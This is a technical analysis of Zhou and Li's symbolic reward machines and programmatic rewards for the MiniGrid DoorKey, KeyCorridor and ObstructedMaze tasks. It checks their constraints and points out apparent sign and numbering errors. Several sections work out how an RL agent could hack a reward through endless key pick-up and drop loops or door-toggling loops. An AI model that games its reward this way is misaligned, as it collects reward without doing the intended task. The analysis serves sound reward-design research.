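#CLOSEDOOR is the number of times the agent has closed the door. The guard on closing is there because the agent may blunder a great deal early in training. If it lost something every time it closed the door, the losses could add up to more than the reward for unlocking, and the agent might learn to stay away from the door for good. The guard is supposed to stop the penalties before that happens.

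This example episode uses made-up values: 1 for the goal (?1), 0.5 for unlocking (?2), −0.1 for closing the door (?3), 0.1 for picking up the key (?4) and −0.1 for dropping it (?5). The agent picks up the key, drops it and picks it up again, for rewards of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.1. It unlocks the door for 0.5, closes it for −0.1 and opens it again for 0. It drops the key, now for a reward of 0, and reaches the goal for 1. The undiscounted total is 1.5.

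The rule about reaching the goal supports several choices in this machine. The agent can't reach the goal without unlocking the door, so unlocking is a natural place to divide the episode and give a reward. The agent needs the key first, so there is a reward for picking it up in "Before Unlocking". No trajectory reaches the goal while still in "Before Unlocking", so the machine needs no Reach_Goal arrow there. The rule about dropping the key supports the arrow with ?5, because dropping the key before unlocking the door undoes progress and the agent has to pick it up again.

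Other parts of the machine come from the designer's own knowledge of DoorKey rather than from either rule. Dropping the key after unlocking the door carries no penalty because the key has no further use, and closing the door is redundant because the agent only has to walk through it.

The two rules would also support a machine with a "key found" state, as in an ordinary reward machine that rewards only the first pick-up. That machine would need no penalty for dropping the key. Zhou and Li leave it to a human engineer, who writes the machine by hand, to judge which design to use and whether a prerequisite step should earn a reward at all. Deleting both formulas from the appendix would not change the machine, the inequalities or the learned values.

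The machine also doesn't check the rules while it runs. If a faulty labelling function marked a step as an unlocking while the key lay on the floor, the machine would still give a reward of ?2.

### The same reward as a program

In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, the reward function is a program with gaps, called a sketch. The idea comes from program synthesis, where a person writes the outline of a program and a computer fills in missing details. A sketch may be a constant, a hole, the input trajectory, or a function applied to smaller sketches. The program returns a list with one reward per step. It does this by first computing the list for the trajectory without its last step and then adding the reward for that step. For DoorKey, in simplified notation, the last reward is

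```
reach_goal    ->  ?1
unlock_door   ->  ?2
close_door    ->  0 if ?3 * count(close_door) + ?2 < 0, otherwise ?3
pick_up_key   ->  0 if count(unlock_door) > 0, otherwise ?4
drop_key      ->  0 if count(unlock_door) > 0, otherwise ?5
anything else ->  0
```

where count(…) is the number of such events in the trajectory so far, including the current step. The program has no internal states. When the agent picks up or drops the key, the program searches the past for an unlocking, which gives the same information as the machine's state. A designer can also write any reward machine as a sketch by adding a variable for the state.

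The two versions differ in two cases. First, if the sum in the test for door closings is exactly 0, the program applies the penalty ?3 and the machine doesn't. With ?2 = 0.5, ?3 = −0.1 and both counts including the current closing, the program penalizes five closings and the machine four. Second, the program gives ?1 whenever the agent reaches the goal, while the machine in the table gives it only if the agent has unlocked the door. The rule about reaching the goal guarantees that the agent can't get there without unlocking the door in DoorKey. But in a grid with a hole in the wall, an agent that reached the goal through the hole would get ?1 from the program and nothing from the machine.

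Holes inside conditions make the reward harder to learn than the weighted sums of older IRL methods. In a weighted sum, doubling one weight doubles its contribution. Suppose instead that unlocking the door is worth 0.5, each penalized closing adds ?3, and the agent closes the door ten times. If ?3 is −0.1, the program penalizes five closings, for a total of −0.5. At −0.2 it penalizes two, for a total of −0.4, at −0.3 it penalizes one, and at −0.6 it penalizes none. The total jumps as ?3 changes, and a harsher penalty per closing can reduce the total penalty.

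### Five conditions on the values

The symbolic constraint for DoorKey has five parts, and both papers print the same ones.

| Condition | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| ?1 is at least as large as every other value | Reward reaching the goal |
| ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0 | Penalize dropping an unused key |
| ?2 is at least as large as ?3, ?4 and ?5 | Reward unlocking the door |
| ?3 ≤ 0 | Penalize closing the door |
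| ?3 + ?2 ≤ 0 | Penalize door toggling mildly |

Written out in full, these are ten comparisons, each between two values or between a value and zero. The earlier paper's definition also allows "or" and "not" in a constraint, but *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* uses only "and", so every comparison has to hold.

The step from the temporal rules to these inequalities is as informal as the step to the machine. The rule about reaching the goal orders three events in time, but the conditions on ?1 and ?2 order values by size, so a designer has to supply the idea that later milestones should be worth more. The condition on ?4 and ?5 is closer to its rule, because if a drop sends the agent back to where it was before the pick-up, the pick-up and drop together should earn nothing.

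That condition doesn't determine the sign of either value, so it allows 0.1 for dropping the key and −0.1 for picking it up, the opposite of its stated purpose. A designer can exclude this by adding ?4 ≥ 0, and ?5 ≤ 0 then follows.

### Picking up and dropping the key forever

A penalty for dropping the key that is smaller than the reward for picking it up still leaves this loop profitable, as *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* warns. Neither paper puts a number on the loop, but the calculation is short. An agent that picks up the key at once, drops it at the next step and continues in this way has a return of

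(?4 + γ·?5) / (1 − γ²).

With ?4 = 0.1 and the discount factor γ = 0.99 that both papers use, this gives:

| Penalty for dropping the key (?5) | Value of the endless loop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.03 |
| −0.05 | 2.54 |
| −0.1 | 0.05 |
| −0.11 | −0.45 |

If unlocking is worth 0.5 and the goal is worth 1, an agent that picks up the key once and finishes the task earns at most 0.1 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.6, even without discounting. The loop in the second row is worth 2.54, and it can earn more than finishing even in a finite episode. If the agent unlocks the door 10 steps after picking up the key and reaches the goal 10 steps after that, finishing is worth about 1.37 with discounting, and the loop overtakes it within 80 steps.

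The condition ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0 excludes a penalty of −0.05 but accepts −0.1, which still gives the loop a small positive value. The reward and the penalty cancel only in an undiscounted sum. Because the drop comes one step later, its penalty is discounted to 0.099, and the agent gains 0.001 on every round. To remove this gain, the designer would need ?4 + γ·?5 ≤ 0, which here means a penalty of at least 0.1011 in magnitude, rounding up.

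The remaining 0.05 does no harm, though. Each drop after the first pick-up loses the agent at least 0.1, and the next pick-up earns 0.1 at a later step, so the two together are a net loss after discounting. An agent that picks up the key and holds it gets 0.1, which is more than any loop can give it, however long it waits between dropping the key and picking it up again. If it then unlocks the door and reaches the goal, it gets even more. So the printed condition prevents this kind of reward hacking, even though it ignores the discount factor.

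### A mild penalty that isn't mild

The last condition in the list, ?3 + ?2 ≤ 0, doesn't fit its stated purpose. According to the earlier paper's appendix, it keeps the penalty for closing the door limited, but that would require ?3 + ?2 ≥ 0. As written, if unlocking is worth 0.5, the condition requires a penalty of at least 0.5.

The agent can pick up the key again and again, so the key needs a condition that stops it from earning reward in a loop. The agent can unlock the door only once, so there is no loop to prevent. The analogy with the key therefore doesn't justify the printed sign as a way to make unlocking and then closing the door earn nothing in total.

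The printed sign also conflicts with the guard that is supposed to cap the penalties. What happens depends on whether the count includes the closing that the agent is performing at that moment. Neither paper tests the two conditions against each other. With ?2 = 0.5 and an agent that keeps closing the door, the results are:

| Penalty per closing (?3) | Count includes the current closing | Count covers earlier closings only |
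|---|---|---|
| −0.6 (fits the printed sign) | no penalties, total 0 | one penalty, total −0.6 |
| −0.2 (fits the opposite sign) | two penalties, total −0.4 | three penalties, total −0.6 |

In the first row, if the count includes the current closing, the guard is 1 × (−0.6) + 0.5 = −0.1 at the first closing. This is not greater than 0, so the agent pays nothing, and later closings only lower the number further. The same happens for every pair of values that satisfies the printed condition. The machine never pays ?3, and no demonstration can provide any information about its value. (In the program, which tests for "less than 0", there is one exception: if ?3 is exactly −?2, the agent pays once.)

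If the count covers only earlier closings, it is zero at the first closing and the guard is 0.5. The agent receives a penalty of 0.6 once and never again. But that single penalty already exceeds the reward for unlocking the door, which the guard was meant to prevent.

Only one of the four cases matches what Zhou and Li describe. In that case, the sign is the opposite and the count includes the current closing, so the agent is penalized twice and keeps 0.1 of its reward for unlocking. The program counts this way, and so does the machine on the most natural reading of the definition, because a guard takes the trajectory up to and including the current action. The most likely explanation is therefore that the sign in the table is reversed, in which case both papers contain the same error.

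The experiments don't show whether the code has the same sign. Agents learned DoorKey under the constraint, but the task doesn't require closing the door, so an agent can learn it whether the penalty for closing is large, small or zero.

### A cone of acceptable rewards

Each way of filling the five holes is a point in a five-dimensional space. Every comparison in the constraint has the form u ≤ 0, where u is a weighted sum of the holes with no constant added, so it keeps one side of a flat surface through the origin, the point where all five values are zero. If a point satisfies u ≤ 0, so does that point multiplied by any number that is zero or greater. If two points satisfy it, so does their sum. The region that remains is therefore a convex cone with its tip at the origin, though neither paper describes its shape.

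The all-zero reward is therefore always acceptable. This is the same degenerate solution that plain IRL allows, and the inequalities don't remove it. Two other points in the cone are also instructive:

- If ?1 = 1 and the other values are 0, every condition holds. This is the default reward, which gives the agent no guidance before it reaches the goal.
- If all five values are −1, every condition holds as well. No value exceeds ?1 or ?2, and both sums are −2. Under this reward the agent loses 1 by reaching the goal, and the best it can do is stand still.

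The second case depends on the doubtful sign. If the condition were ?3 + ?2 ≥ 0 instead of the printed one, ?2 would have to be at least −?3, which is zero or more because ?3 ≤ 0. Since ?1 is at least as large as ?2, neither reaching the goal nor unlocking the door could then be penalized. The all-zero reward and the default reward would still satisfy the conditions.

The cone also leaves the scale open. If a designer doubles all five values, every reward from the machine doubles too. The guard on closing the door gives the same results, because both of its terms double. An agent that only maximises its return behaves the same under both versions. But Zhou and Li train agents with an entropy term in the objective, which also rewards acting randomly. For these agents, values a thousand times smaller would make the task almost irrelevant. A designer could settle the scale by fixing ?1 at 1,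 which would also exclude the all-zero reward and the reward of −1 for everything, but not the default reward.

*Programmatic Reward Design by Example* acknowledges that values which satisfy the constraint may still make a poor reward function, because whether a reward helps also depends on how likely the agent is to get from one event to another. Suppose a task has a start A, a finish B and an intermediate event C. To use made-up numbers, an attempt to go straight from A to B succeeds 1 time in 100. The agent gets from A to C half the time, but from C to B only 1 time in 100, so the route through C succeeds 1 time in 200. A reward for reaching C can satisfy every inequality that ranks B above C, yet the agent will collect it often and may spend much of its training on the worse route. The inequalities contain no information about these probabilities. An expert who goes straight to B does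 provide some, so the values have to come from demonstrations as well.

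## The key in an unknown room: rewarding search without rewarding wandering

In DoorKey, the key lies on the agent's side of the wall, so the agent never has to open a door to look for it. In KeyCorridor it does. The official description of the environment, the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor*, puts the key in another room and adds that the agent's instruction contains no clue about which one. The agent has to find the key, unlock a further room, drop the key and pick up a ball, which ends the episode. The default reward for picking up the ball is

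1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed)

and a failed episode earns 0. An agent that finishes in a tenth of the allowed steps gets 0.91, and one that finishes at the last moment gets 0.1.

A reward for the ball alone gives no guidance during the search. In the slides for their 2022 talk, Zhou and Li report that standard reinforcement learning fails on the task with this reward, and that methods that add a bonus for exploring don't solve it efficiently. To guide the search, a designer has to decide how much to reward opening a door, although nobody knows in advance which door the key is behind.

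### Three rules about keys and doors

Zhou and Li write three temporal rules for the task. With slightly shorter names and one quantifier moved, they are:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| The agent drops the key between unlocking the door and picking up the ball | (Unlock_Door@t₂ ∧ Pick_Up_Target@t₁) → ∃t ∈ [t₂, t₁]. Drop_Key@t |
| The agent opens some door before it first picks up the key | (Pick_Up_Key@t ∧ ∀t′ < t. ¬Pick_Up_Key@t′) → ∃t″ < t. Open_Door@t″ |
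| The agent opens some door before it unlocks one | Unlock_Door@t → ∃t′ < t. Open_Door@t′ |

In the appendix, the "for all" quantifier in the rule about finding the key is moved to the front of the formula. This is the same slip as in DoorKey, but here it is almost harmless. Read literally, the formula requires that a door was opened before almost every pick-up, not just the first. If the agent opened a door before its first pick-up, it also opened one before all the later ones.

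*Programmatic Reward Design by Example* notes that the agent can carry only one object at a time, so the rule about dropping the key always holds. This rule supports a reward for dropping the key after the agent unlocks the door. Dropping it earlier deserves a penalty, as in DoorKey, so the reward function needs separate internal states for the two situations.

The rules about opening doors can fail if the key is in the room where the agent starts. The official description makes this very unlikely, but for a related version of the task in the BabyAI collection, the Farama Foundation says only that the key is "in a random room".

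The rule about unlocking also adds nothing to the rule about finding the key, because the agent can't unlock the door without the key. If it always opens a door before it first picks up the key, it always opens one before it unlocks. Neither formula gives information about doors the agent opens after finding the key.

### What an opened door is worth

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 0.05 for opening a door and no penalty for closing one. An agent that opens and closes the nearest door forever receives 0.05 every second step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its discounted return is 0.05 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 2.5, which is more than a reward of 1 for the ball. A penalty of 0.05 for closing a door would reduce the return from this loop to nearly zero. But the agent would still have a reason to visit every door in the maze, even after it has seen the key. Zhou and Li describe this form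 of reward hacking as searching exhaustively for doors to open.

Giving no reward for opening doors removes the incentive but also the guidance, so the agent wanders until it happens to find the key. A penalty for opening doors is worse, because it discourages an action the agent must take. At the other extreme, the designer could work out the best route and reward each step along it. Zhou and Li reject this as cumbersome and useless in any other layout, and MiniGrid rearranges the objects and doors in every episode.

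Until the agent finds the key, we can't tell from the rules which door was worth opening, because there is no later event to infer it from.

### An advance on the reward for the key

Zhou and Li's machine gives the agent a small reward each time it opens a door, stops giving these rewards when their total gets too large, and subtracts that total from the reward for picking up the key. The table is a reconstruction of the machine from the appendix, and the published diagram may differ in details, such as the states in which closing a door carries a penalty.

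| Internal state | Event | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before Finding Key | Open a door, while the guard is true | ?5 |
| Before Finding Key | Close a door | ?8 |
| Before Finding Key | Pick up the key (then move to Before Unlocking) | ?2 minus the payments for doors so far |
| Before Unlocking | Open a door, while a similar guard is true | ?5 |
| Before Unlocking | Drop the key | ?6 |
| Before Unlocking | Unlock the door (then move to After Unlocking) | ?4 minus the payments for doors since finding the key |
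| After Unlocking | Drop the key | ?3 |
| After Unlocking | Pick up the key again | ?7 |
| After Unlocking | Pick up the ball (then move to End) | ?1 |

A counter called #OPENDOOR_PRE records how many times the agent has opened a door before finding the key. The guard on the payment is

#OPENDOOR_PRE × (?8 − ?5) + ?2 > 0.

To see how this works, take the made-up values ?2 = 0.5 for finding the key, ?5 = 0.05 for opening a door and ?8 = −0.05 for closing one. Each opening then lowers the left side of the guard by 0.1. Suppose the agent opens six doors, closes none, and finds the key behind the sixth:

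| Event | Left side of the guard | Reward | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens door 1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Opens door 2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Opens door 3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Opens door 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Opens door 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Opens door 6 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Picks up the key | – | 0.5 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.50 |

The counter here includes the current opening. If it included only earlier ones, the machine would reward five door openings and the key would be worth 0.25, but the total would still be 0.5. An agent that finds the key behind the first door gets 0.05 for the door and 0.45 for the key, which also adds up to 0.5. Opening more doors therefore can't increase the total. An agent that never finds the key keeps its reward for opening doors, but that reward is at most 0.2.

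Without the deduction, the agent in the table would receive a total reward of 0.7 and the agent that needed only one door would receive 0.55, so wandering would increase the reward. With the deduction, both agents receive the same undiscounted total, and discounting favours the faster one. An agent that opens a door at step 10 and picks up the key at step 20 receives a total of 0.41, discounted to the start of the episode. An agent that opens doors at steps 10, 20, 30 and 40 and picks up the key at step 60 receives 0.32.

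The deduction requires one correction to the text. For the reward on finding the key, the appendix prints

?2 − #OPENDOOR_PRE_REWARDED × ?3,

where the counter records the openings for which the machine has paid. But ?3 is the reward for dropping the key after the unlocking, and the guard in the same passage uses ?5 for opening a door. Zhou and Li explain that the term subtracts the reward gained from opening doors, so ?5 appears to be meant. With ?3 = 0, the printed version would deduct nothing.

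### Why the guard includes closing

A simpler guard would compare only the total reward for opening doors with the reward for the key. With the same values, it would be 0.5 − 0.05 × #OPENDOOR_PRE > 0, and the machine would reward opening nine doors, for a total of 0.45. That would leave only 0.05 for the key. Including ?8 stops the door rewards earlier and leaves more of the reward for the key.

It also protects a clumsy agent. If the agent opens four doors and closes each of them again, it gains 0.2 and loses 0.2, but finding the key still adds 0.3, so it ends with a net reward of 0.3. Zhou and Li have this case in mind when they compare equal numbers of openings and closings. The protection is limited, however. If every closing subtracts 0.05, an agent that opens and closes doors ten times before it finds the key ends with 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.

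The symbolic constraint requires ?5 − ?8 ≤ ?2, with the stated purpose of rewarding door opening moderately. At the first opening, this guard is true exactly when ?5 − ?8 is less than ?2, so the inequality ensures that the machine rewards opening at least one door unless the two sides are equal. In DoorKey, by contrast, the printed inequality disables its guard.

The machine's counter goes up whenever the agent opens a door, so the agent can use up all the door-opening rewards on one door by opening it four times and closing it three times in between. It gains only 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 by this, but no door-opening rewards remain to guide the rest of the search. The earlier program, from *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, avoids the problem by keeping a set of the doors the agent has already opened and rewarding only new ones. It identifies each door by its position relative to where the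 agent started, which it works out from the past states.

Once the agent finds the key, a new counter starts, and the reward for unlocking replaces the reward for the key. The program sets separate limits for the two stages because the agent may have to go from door to door to find the key, but may well have spotted the locked door on the way. None of the three rules contains this knowledge about the task. It suggests that rewards in the later stage matter less, and a designer could reasonably leave them out.

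### Four rewards for the same maze

The four rewards that Zhou and Li compared in KeyCorridor were, from worst to best, an ordinary reward machine with hand-set values, whose agents achieved nothing in 5 million steps, a symbolic reward machine with the same values, the same symbolic machine with revised values, and the same one with learned values. They trained the agents in a 7 × 7 maze and measured the average default reward. The hand-set values were:

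- 1 for ?1
- 0.5 for ?4
- 0.1 for ?5 and ?6
- 0 for ?2 and ?3
- −0.1 for ?7 and ?8

For the revised values, Zhou and Li raised ?2 to 0.1 and lowered ?6 to 0. Each reward has one learning curve, from one small maze, so the order of the four rewards is more informative than the gaps between them.

The numbering seems to change within the paper, which makes it harder to compare the hand-set values with the inequalities. In the appendix, ?3 is the reward for dropping the key after unlocking and ?6 is the penalty for dropping it before. But Zhou and Li describe the hand-set values as rewarding the drop after unlocking, even though ?3 is 0 and ?6 is 0.1. They also give ?6 + ?7 ≤ 0 as a constraint from this example, where the appendix has ?3 + ?7 ≤ 0. A swap of ?3 and ?6 would explain both discrepancies.

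Apart from fixing signs and making the ball the largest reward, the appendix lists three inequalities. The hand-set values fare as follows:

| Inequality, in words | First values, appendix numbering | First values, ?3 and ?6 exchanged | Revised values, either numbering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door minus closing one is at most the reward for finding the key | 0.2 ≤ 0: fails | 0.2 ≤ 0: fails | 0.2 ≤ 0.1: fails |
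| Finding the key plus dropping it unused is at most 0 | 0.1 ≤ 0: fails | 0 ≤ 0: holds | 0.1 ≤ 0: fails |
| Dropping the used key plus picking it up again is at most 0 | −0.1 ≤ 0: holds | 0 ≤ 0: holds | −0.1 ≤ 0: holds |

Neither set of values satisfies the paper's constraint. Under the more likely numbering, the revised values break one more inequality than the original values, but agents trained with them perform better. At least in this maze, a reward can be useful without satisfying the inequalities.

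The inequality about dropping an unused key may simply be too strict. In DoorKey, a similar one prevents a loop in which the agent picks up and drops the key for profit. In KeyCorridor, according to *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, the reward is for picking up the key the first time, so there is no such loop. With ?2 = 0.5, the inequality nevertheless demands a penalty of at least 0.5 for each drop. An agent that has just collected 0.5 for its search loses all of it by dropping the key once, and an untrained agent will do that often. (Zhou and Li later test what happens without inequalities that combine several values.)

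If the guard in this experiment has the form given in the appendix, the other failure means that the symbolic reward machine gives no reward for opening doors until the agent has found the key. With the first values, the guard's left side at the first door is 1 × (−0.1 − 0.1) + 0 = −0.2. With the revised values it is −0.1, so the machine still gives no reward for doors, although finding the key now brings a reward of 0.1. (If the counter left out the current opening, the revised machine would give 0.1 for the first door and then nothing for the key.) Once the agent has found the key, the guard would compare the same 0.2 per door with the 0.5 for unlocking, which is enough to reward two openings.

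The hand-set experiment therefore can't show that an advance helps the agent find the key, because the machine with the guards probably gave no advance during that search. It is better evidence that unlimited rewards for opening doors are harmful, but even that conclusion needs care. The ordinary machine subtracted 0.1 for closing a door, as much as it gave for opening one, so its agents could not have gained reward overall by opening and closing the same door. Zhou and Li don't report what these agents did instead.

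### More doors than the advance covers

Limiting the number of rewarded openings prevents wandering, but it also limits how much search the reward can guide. With ?2 = 0.5, ?5 = 0.05 and ?8 = −0.05, the machine rewards four openings, however large the maze is. *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* acknowledges this and predicts that a learned program will work in a larger maze only if the number of doors doesn't change too much.

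Suppose that the key is equally likely to be behind any of 5 unlocked doors and that the agent tries them in random order. It finds the key within the first four openings 80% of the time, so the rewards for opening doors usually last until the end of the search. With 20 doors, that probability falls to 20%, and the agent needs 10.5 openings on average. From the fifth opening onwards, it gets no reward until it picks up the key, so for most of the search it is in the same situation as under the default reward.

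Zhou and Li used values learned in a 7 × 7 maze to train agents in 10 × 10 and 16 × 16 mazes, where the agents learned in significantly fewer steps than under the default reward. The larger mazes had bigger rooms but the same number of rows. The three mazes are named S3R3, S4R3 and S6R3, and in the Farama Foundation's notation S is the size of a room and R is the number of rows. The rooms therefore grew from 3 to 4 and 6 tiles, while the number of rows stayed at three. Sides of 7, 10 and 16 tiles also each fit three rooms in a row with shared walls. The learned values therefore coped with longer walks between doors, but these tests didn't cover mazes with many more doors.

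A designer who expects 20 doors could make the reward for each opening smaller. For a reward of 0.5 to cover all 20 openings, ?5 − ?8 must be below 0.025. Values of 0.012 and −0.012 would work and leave 0.26 for the key, but they would cut the reward for each opening to about a quarter of what it was. Demonstrations from the small maze can't supply these values, because an expert there never has to open 20 doors.

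## The key in the box: paying for steps after their result is known

The KeyCorridor machine rewards the agent for opening doors but doesn't identify which door led to the key. The trajectory contains that information once the agent has the key. Zhou and Li use this kind of information in ObstructedMaze, where keys are in boxes and balls are in front of the locked doors. The machine for this task gives provisional rewards for exploratory steps, then revises the rewards for earlier steps when the agent unlocks a door.

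### Boxes, balls and one object at a time

The largest version of the maze is a 3 × 3 grid of rooms with the blue target ball in one of the four corners (Farama Foundation, *Obstructed Maze Full V1*). A small version has two rooms and one locked door (Farama Foundation, *Obstructed Maze Dlhb*). Zhou and Li learn their reward values in a variant called ObstructedMaze-2Dlhb, which they describe as having two rooms, and then use them in the nine-room maze.

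The agent can carry only one object, so it must drop the ball that blocked the door before picking up the key, and drop the key before picking up the target. Even the shortest solution therefore involves seven events: picking up the ball, dropping it, opening the box, picking up the key, unlocking the door, dropping the key and picking up the target. The agent receives the default reward only for the last event.

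*Programmatic Reward Design by Example* notes that because the agent can carry only one object at a time, it will almost inevitably pick up and drop the same objects several times. This makes individual steps hard to judge. Dropping a ball may clear the way to a door, or it may just put the ball back where it was. The boxes are all grey, so the agent also can't tell which key a box contains before opening it.

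### Four steps behind every unlocking

The machine uses the four rules that trace an unlocking at step t back to earlier steps. Here they are side by side, with the faulty intervals corrected:

| Earlier step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Opening the box that held this key | Unlock_C_Door@t → ∃t₁ < t. (Open_Box@t₁ ∧ Find_C_Key@(t₁+1)) |
| The last pick-up of the ball at this door | Unlock_X_Door@t → ∃t₂ < t. (Pick_Up_X_Ball@t₂ ∧ ∀u ∈ (t₂, t]. ¬Pick_Up_X_Ball@u) |
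| The last pick-up of this key | Unlock_C_Door@t → ∃t₃ < t. (Pick_Up_C_Key@t₃ ∧ ∀u ∈ (t₃, t]. ¬Pick_Up_C_Key@u) |
| The last drop of a ball | Unlock_Door@t → ∃t₄ < t. (Drop_Ball@t₄ ∧ ∀u ∈ (t₄, t]. ¬Drop_Ball@u) |

The rule about dropping a ball contains neither the door's colour C nor its position X, so it can pick out the wrong step when there are several balls. Suppose the agent clears the blue door and drops its ball at step 5, then clears the red door and drops that ball at step 9. If it then unlocks the blue door, the rule picks out the last drop, at step 9, instead of the one at step 5 that mattered for the blue door.

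In the earlier paper, the stated purpose of this step is to find where the agent put the ball to unblock the door. A rule that looks for the first drop after t₂ would do this. The agent carries one object at a time, so the next thing it drops after picking up the ball at this door must be that ball.

### Provisional rewards

The machine has only three internal states: a start state, "After Seeing the Target" and "End". Zhou and Li explain that dividing this task into sub-tasks is far from adequate. The agent can't see through walls or closed doors, so once it has seen the target, a blue ball, it has no more doors to unlock. From then on, the machine responds only when the agent picks up the target, picks up a key or drops a key.

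The start state covers the search. In this state the machine gives a reward for five kinds of exploratory act: opening a box (?6), picking up a ball (?7), picking up a key (?8), dropping a ball (?9) and dropping a key (?10). Neither the text nor the constraint table assigns ?10 to an event, but dropping a key is the only one left. The reward is subject to a guard of the same type as the one on opening doors in KeyCorridor:

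?5 + #OPENBOX × (?3 − ?6) + #PICKUPBALL × (?3 − ?7) + … > 0

The dots stand for similar terms covering the other three acts. The reward for unlocking a door is ?5, and the penalty for a meaningless move is ?3. Each counter returns to 0 when the agent unlocks a door, so the agent gets a new allowance for the next one.

### Rewriting the stored rewards

A reinforcement learning algorithm stores the agent's recent steps and their rewards in a buffer and uses them to update the policy. In this design, the machine can change the rewards in that buffer. When the agent unlocks a door at step t, the machine does the following:

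1. It finds the step at which the agent last unlocked a door.
2. It sets the stored rewards for all exploratory acts since then to 0.
3. It uses the four rules to find t₁, t₂, t₃ and t₄.
4. It stores a reward for each of those four steps.

Rewriting a stored reward goes beyond the formal definition of a symbolic reward machine, in which a reward term takes the trajectory so far and returns one number for the latest step. Here the final reward for opening a box depends on what the agent does later. Zhou and Li treat the rewriting as an additional block of code and warn readers not to confuse the stored reward with the machine's output at the current step.

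The rewriting also has to happen before the algorithm uses the rewards. PPO, one of the two learning algorithms in these experiments, normally discards its stored steps after each update. If an update falls between opening the box and unlocking the door, the agent has already learned from the provisional reward. The hyperparameter tables in the two papers don't give the buffer length, so it is unclear how often this happened.

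### One unlocking, before and after

The following example uses made-up values: 0.5 for unlocking a door (?5), −0.01 for a meaningless move (?3), 0 for dropping a key (?10) and 0.1 for each of the other four exploratory acts. Each of those four acts lowers the left side of the guard by 0.11. The counters include the current act.

| Step | Event | Left side of the guard | Reward at first | Reward after rewriting |
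|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Picks up the ball at the blue door | 0.39 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | Drops the ball | 0.28 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | Opens a box with a red key | 0.17 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 8 | Opens the box with the blue key | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 9 | Sees the blue key | – | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Picks up the blue key | −0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 15 | Unlocks the blue door | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | Total | | 0.9 | 0.9 |

At first, the agent gets no reward for picking up the blue key, because opening the box with the red key used up the last of the allowance. The rewriting moves 0.1 from opening that box to picking up the blue key, and the total stays the same. If the reward for unlocking were larger, such as 1, the allowance would cover all five acts, and the rewriting would reduce the total by 0.1.

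*Credit assignment* is the problem of deciding which earlier steps deserve credit for a later success. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually solve it statistically. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward of 0.5 for unlocking is worth 0.457 at step 6 and 0.466 at step 8, so in this one episode the two boxes look almost equally useful. The algorithm would need many episodes, some with the red key's box opened and some without, to learn that this box makes no difference to the blue door. The rules separate the two boxes after a single episode because the designer has already written down what an unlocking depends on. This works only if the designer thought of the dependency and the labelling function recognises the events.

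The box with the red key may still prove useful. Suppose the agent sees the red key at step 7 and unlocks the red door at step 34. The machine then resets the exploratory rewards from step 16 onwards, but the rule about the box requires only that t₁ < t. Read literally, the rule also applies to step 6, so the machine rewards that step after all if it is still in the buffer.

If the agent never uses the red key, it gets no reward for opening that box, although it could not have known what was inside. The rewritten reward therefore partly reflects luck. An agent that chooses at random between the two boxes and stops when it finds the blue key always gets 0.1 for the right box, but half the time it also opens the other box without reward. The average reward per box falls as the agent has to open more boxes. If it opens six for one unlocking, the average is less than 0.02.

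In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, Zhou and Li wait to reward steps because they find it cumbersome to judge everything the agent does in this maze before it has achieved anything. They compare their design with hindsight experience replay, which also revises stored experience afterwards. They say existing work of that type bases rewards on the agent's distance from a target, which doesn't suit this task. In a maze of locked rooms, an agent can be right next to the target with a wall in between.

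### Making an unlocking worth more than the search

One inequality in the symbolic constraint compares the reward for unlocking a door with the rewards for the exploratory acts:

?5 ≥ ?6 + ?7 + ?8 + ?9 + ?10

In the example, the inequality is 0.5 ≥ 0.4. According to the earlier paper, the inequality and the guard together ensure that exploring never earns more reward than unlocking doors.

The guard is enough to limit the provisional rewards. If the agent has performed n exploratory acts, the machine rewards the latest one only if the total value of all n, plus n times the size of the penalty ?3, is less than ?5. As long as none of the five values is negative, the provisional rewards between two unlockings therefore add up to less than ?5. The agent never loses reward by unlocking a door, because even if the rewriting deleted every provisional reward, the 0.5 for the unlocking would more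 than replace them.

The inequality matters more for the rewritten rewards because, as Zhou and Li describe the procedure, the guard doesn't apply to them. The four steps behind an unlocking earn ?6 + ?7 + ?8 + ?9, and the inequality keeps this sum at or below ?5 provided that ?10 isn't negative. But no row of the table fixes the sign of ?10. If dropping a key were worth −1, the other four terms could add up to 1.5 while an unlocking is worth 0.5, and the inequality would still hold. Adding the constraint ?10 ≥ 0 would fix this, as would leaving ?10 out of the sum, since dropping a key isn't one of the four steps.

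The 2022 table contains a conflict as well. It has one column for the full constraint and one for a weaker version that mostly fixes signs:

| Label in the 2022 table | Full constraint | Sign-only constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Reward opening door | ?3 ≤ 0 | ?3 ≤ 0 |
| Reward opening door (second row with this label) | ?4 ≥ 0 | ?4 ≥ 0 |
| Penalize meaningless move | ?3 ≤ 0 | ?3 ≥ 0 |

In the sign-only column, ?3 must be both at most 0 and at least 0, so it is 0 and the penalty for meaningless moves disappears. In the full constraint, the signs agree, but the first label describes a reward while its inequality requires a penalty or zero. The table in the earlier paper has one row for opening doors, with ?4 ≥ 0, and one for meaningless moves, with ?3 ≤ 0. The extra row and the reversed sign in the later table are therefore probably copying errors. The printed table doesn't show which sign the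 code used in the sign-only experiment.

### Three designs in two mazes

Zhou and Li built three symbolic reward machines for this task. SRM1 is the one described so far. SRM3 leaves out the rewriting, so its provisional rewards are final. SRM2 also leaves it out, but limits the rewards for doors. Once the agent has earned more from opening and unlocking doors than ?2, the reward for seeing the target, SRM2 stops rewarding doors and exploratory acts until the agent sees the target.

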